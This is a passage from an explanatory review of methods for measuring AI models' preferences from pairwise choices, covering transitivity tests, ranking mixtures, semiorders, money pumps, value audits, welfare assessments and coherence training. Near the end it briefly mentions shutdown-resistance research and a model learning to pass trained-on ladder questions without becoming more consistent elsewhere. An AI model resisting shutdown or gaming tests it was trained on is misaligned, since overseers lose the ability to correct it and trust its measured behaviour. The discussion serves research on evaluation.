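| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97* (not given) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) |

An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks. The two counts near 5 are also uncertain because they are close to the limit and because the method recovered five rankings less accurately than four in simulated data.

All 27 published excesses are statistically significant, although the smallest is only 0.02 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues' null hypothesis assumes the same noise for every item, so rejecting it doesn't rule out a Thurstonian model with unequal variances. Unequal noise is plausible here, since an AI model may have learned the half-lives of some isotopes much better than others. They therefore go too far in concluding that no single utility scale, however noisy, can explain the choices.

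A test of weak stochastic transitivity would help separate the explanations, because unequal variances can't produce a cycle of true majorities. The single cycle in GPT-OSS's choices about the runaway car is weak evidence, because 50 items make 19,600 triads and some will form cycles by chance. The appendix describes a measure of violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but the results table covers only strong stochastic transitivity and the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply.

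The counts of rankings raise another problem for the paper's explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking. A single Bradley-Terry scale satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without added coin flips, so these eight fits can't explain the violations. The violations are not much smaller in these eight combinations, where the excess averages 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 in the other 19 with a published figure. On the runaway car task, Gemma 4 has one ranking and a larger excess than GPT-OSS, which has nearly four.

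Label bias may account for some of the excess. The paper's algorithm, as printed, labels each pair of items with two random letters and keeps them for all wordings, orders and repeats. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If the letters add 1 to the log-odds of x against y, x beats y 88% of the time. If they subtract 1 from the log-odds of x against z, x beats z only 73% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity by 15 percentage points, and would do so in every wording and order. According to the introduction, the results hold after controlling for label bias, but the reported controls cover only wording and order.

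Label bias doesn't directly explain why the mixture usually predicted held-out pairs better than a single scale, since the letters labeling a held-out pair are unrelated to those labeling the other pairs. But Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to win counts that combined all wordings and orders, so a "ranking" in the mixture could come from a particular wording. This may be the more likely explanation for Qwen 2.5, which answers without reasoning first, so it has little opportunity to switch rankings between replies to the same prompt.

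Unequal noise could also explain part of the mixture's advantage. DeepSeek's fitted rankings place Denver near either the top or the bottom of the cities, but a single scale on which Denver is very noisy would predict many of the same choices. The two explanations' predictions differ most for the cities in between. If 40% of the answers place Denver near the top and 60% near the bottom, Denver should beat each of those cities about 40% of the time. If Denver's utility is normally distributed instead, its win rate should rise steadily as the other cities get smaller.

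A more direct check is to ask the model many times to rank the same five or six items in a single reply. If it switches between a few rankings, most replies should match one of them. If some items are noisy, those items should move around while the rest stay in place. Ranking a list is a different task from choosing between two items, so the researcher should also check that the lists agree with the pairwise choices.

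If several rankings exist, reporting only their average can mislead. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes on the runaway car and found three rankings. The main one, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 had only one ranking, which had a correlation of 0.68 with the main human one. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS had dissimilar average rankings, even though some of the rankings within their mixtures agreed.

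However, the number of rankings doesn't measure how many value systems a model has, since OLMo has nearly five rankings on city populations, which are a matter of fact, and fewer than three on the runaway car.

### Comparison on several attributes

A chooser with one stable rule can still produce cycles if the rule considers attributes one at a time, as a lexicographic semiorder does. Take these three gambles:

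| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $50 |
| B | 35% | $45 |
| C | 40% | $40 |

Suppose a model picks the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than seven percentage points, and otherwise picks the one with the larger prize. A and B differ by five points, so it picks A for its larger prize. B and C also differ by five points, so it picks B for the same reason. But A and C differ by ten points, so it picks C for its better chance. These choices form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

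Collecting more answers won't remove this cycle, and a mixture of rankings can't explain it if the majorities are large. If the model makes each of the cycle's three choices 90% of the time, the probabilities add up to 2.7, but a mixture of rankings allows a total of at most 2.

To confirm the rule, the researcher can vary the difference in chance while keeping the difference in prize fixed. The model should switch from the larger prize to the better chance at about the same point each time. Song and colleagues counted cycles in 20 language models, and most ran in the direction this rule predicts, but the counts don't show where the models switch.

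The attributes are harder to identify when the items are texts or outcomes. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo's remaining cycles come from hidden criteria that, when answers are similar in quality, lead it to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A researcher could test this by asking for separate comparisons of accuracy, clarity and length, then checking whether they predict the cycles. If they do, the researcher can report a scale for each attribute and the rule that combines them, but one overall number per item would misrepresent the choices.

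### What violations cost

Decision theorists use the money pump to argue that intransitive preferences are harmful. Suppose a model that buys and sells on someone's behalf prefers gamble A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C and pays a trader $1 to swap C for B, another $1 to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick and colleagues that shows how intransitive preferences expose language models to this kind of exploitation.

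A semiorder has no cycle of strict preferences, but a trader can still exploit a model that accepts swaps between tied items. Suppose c, b and a have utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and two items tie when their utilities differ by less than 1. The model starts with c, swaps it for b, and then swaps b for a, because each pair ties. It prefers c to a, so it pays $1 to get c back.

The model can avoid this loss by swapping only when it strictly prefers the new item. Each swap then raises its utility, so it never returns to an item it gave up. With an ordinary utility function, accepting tied swaps is also safe, because the model never comes to prefer an item that it swapped away in a tie. Whether a semiorder leads to this loss therefore depends on whether the model accepts tied swaps for an item it already owns. Forced choices between two items don't measure this, so the researcher would have to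 tell the model that it owns one item and then offer a swap.

Choices that vary at random can cost a model money even without a cycle. A model that picks x over y 60% of the time may pay to swap y for x and later pay to swap x for y, so a trader who can repeat the offers can eventually collect both payments.

Most studies of preferences don't involve trades, and a more common problem in them is that the ranking depends on which comparison the researcher chooses. The benchmark AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline chatbot. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots using each one in turn as the baseline, and 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. When they compared two rankings at a time, an average of 61% had the same rank in both.

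The majority choices between chatbots contained no cycles, so a utility function could still represent them. But for the ranking not to depend on the baseline, the win rates would have to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a chatbot that beats another also does at least as well as the other against every baseline. The túngara frogs described earlier violated this condition. They usually picked call B over call A, but A did better than B against C, so A would rank above B with C as the baseline.

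Some chatbots would change rank by chance even if the condition held, so a study of baselines should also simulate how much the rankings would change under a fitted Bradley-Terry scale. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a scale to all the results. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, but the method avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline.

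The same problem can arise when a researcher measures preferences by comparing each outcome with one sum of money. If comparing every pair is too expensive, the researcher can use several reference items and report how much the ranking changes from one reference item to another.

### What to report

If a single scale passes the tests, the researcher can report it with its accuracy on close pairs. Otherwise there are four main options.

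The first is a ranking of stable pairs only. The researcher records a preference for x over y if x wins a majority in every combination of wording and order, and marks the other pairs as unresolved. Suppose there are four wordings and two orders, with 20 independent answers for each combination. If a model picks x 80% of the time in every combination, the researcher will record a preference for x 98% of the time, but if it picks x 60% of the time, this falls to 11%. If it picks each option half the time, the researcher will still record a preference for one of them in about one pair in 600. This makes false preferences rare but leaves many weak ones unresolved. The researcher can't treat unresolved pairs as ties, so they shouldn't test this record for a semiorder.

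A semiorder suits data in which ties are part of the result. The report should give the threshold, how the researcher recorded ties, how many answers would have to change for the fit to be perfect, and how far each utility can move without changing the fit. Reporting that range keeps readers from treating the gaps between utilities in one solution as measurements.

A mixture of rankings is worth reporting if it predicts held-out pairs better than a single scale with unequal variances and if the same rankings reappear when the researcher fits the data from each wording separately. Its weights apply only to the prompts in the study, since other prompts could elicit the rankings in different proportions.

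Sometimes it is better not to report a scale. When Yazan swapped the order of the options, nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5's decisive pairs flipped, so the answers couldn't support a precise score for each quality. The researcher can instead publish the choice probabilities and the smallest sets of answers that contradict each other. Inconsistent answers don't prove that the model has no preferences, because another way of asking might reveal them.

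These options matter most for value audits, which measure what outcomes, groups or policies a model favours. A striking result often depends on a few close comparisons. Before reporting that a model would trade ten lives in one country for one in another, an auditor should ask the model about that exact trade, with the options in both orders and the question worded several ways. If the answer changes, the auditor can still report that the model prefers saving many lives to saving few, but not an exchange rate between countries.

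An auditor can also check whether strengthening an outcome makes the model choose it more often, as Ajayi and colleagues did with their ladders. Suitable ladders are hard to write because each step should change only one property. The researchers began with 510 outcomes, found 181 that might work, produced 146 ladders from them, and kept 100 after checks. They asked each question ten times in each order at temperature zero. When a model answers without reasoning, it should usually give the same answer all ten times in a given order, so the win rate against a given statement should usually be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. A fall from 100% to 50% often means that the model began to choose by position, which an auditor should report separately from a true reversal.

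### Task preferences in welfare assessments

Some developers use pairwise choices to study their models' welfare, meaning whether a model has interests that its treatment could harm. They publish the results in system cards (reports on their tests of new models), such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic assessment, the company measured Claude Mythos Preview's preferences among 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models compared, a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted preference. Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a significant preference for tasks involving more agency, such as complex, independent exploration.

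Those tasks form about 6.5 million pairs, so testing every set of four would be impractical. But a correlation across thousands of tasks doesn't require a perfect ranking, because cycles among similar tasks would have little effect on it. A claim about two particular tasks requires stronger evidence. The model should choose the same task in both orders and across wordings.

The tasks also differ in several attributes at once, so a single correlation can hide the rule behind the choices. Suppose a model first compares two tasks on harm, and considers difficulty only when they are about equally harmful. Difficulty might then correlate weakly with preference overall but decide almost every choice between harmless tasks. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs with similar levels of harm would reveal this.

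A ranking also doesn't show whether a model would rather avoid a task. Every task on the list may be acceptable to the model, or none may be. An option to do nothing gives the scale a useful zero point, although earlier experiments showed that the reply format can change how far above or below it a task falls.

The setting may matter too. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that what models say about their own welfare depends heavily on the circumstances of the conversation, so researchers shouldn't assume the answers would be the same elsewhere. Trhlik and colleagues found that pairwise rankings also shift between contexts. A welfare assessment could therefore repeat some of its comparisons during ordinary work and report only the preferences that appear in both settings.

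### Training models to be coherent

Developers could also try to remove the inconsistencies. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes a training penalty that is zero whenever the model's answers are consistent with some utility function, some set of beliefs, or both. A computer can generate the questions and calculate the penalty, so nobody has to label the right answers.

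One version of the penalty applies to probabilities. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, someone can stake 50 cents against each forecast and gain 10 cents whether or not it rains. The penalty is therefore 0.1 per dollar staked. For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency score from the budget test, so the buyer of apples and oranges described earlier, who scored 0.75, has a penalty of 0.25. A third version tests beliefs and utilities together by having the model divide money between investments.

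Because the conditions are exact, a model with no penalty can't fail another test of the same standard on the same answers, but it could still fail on new questions. Andrews suggests having a second model search for questions that expose inconsistencies. He counts a change of answer between two paraphrases as a violation, but recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, since a model's answers as a forecaster need not match its answers as an investor.

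The paper cites several experiments that suggest training can improve coherence, but it reports no training experiments of its own. In one of the cited experiments, language models trained on the predictions of a Bayesian model learned to update probabilities and also became better at new tasks.

Such training could also remove features a developer wants to keep. An efficiency score below 1 can come from a threshold of indifference, so pushing the score to 1 could teach a model to treat trivial differences as decisive. Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown depends on preferential gaps, which the training could also remove.

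Coherence also doesn't show which values a model holds. If one model's choices fit a utility function, a model that made the opposite choice every time would fit one equally well. A model that always picked the item that comes first in the alphabet would also be perfectly coherent. Andrews accepts that developers would still need other training signals to produce good behaviour.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of coherence if the model was trained on it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could provide a reward for training more coherent agents. A model rewarded this way might learn to answer ladder questions consistently without becoming more consistent elsewhere. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on ladders and question formats kept out of training, and check whether its preferences predict what it does outside pairwise questions.
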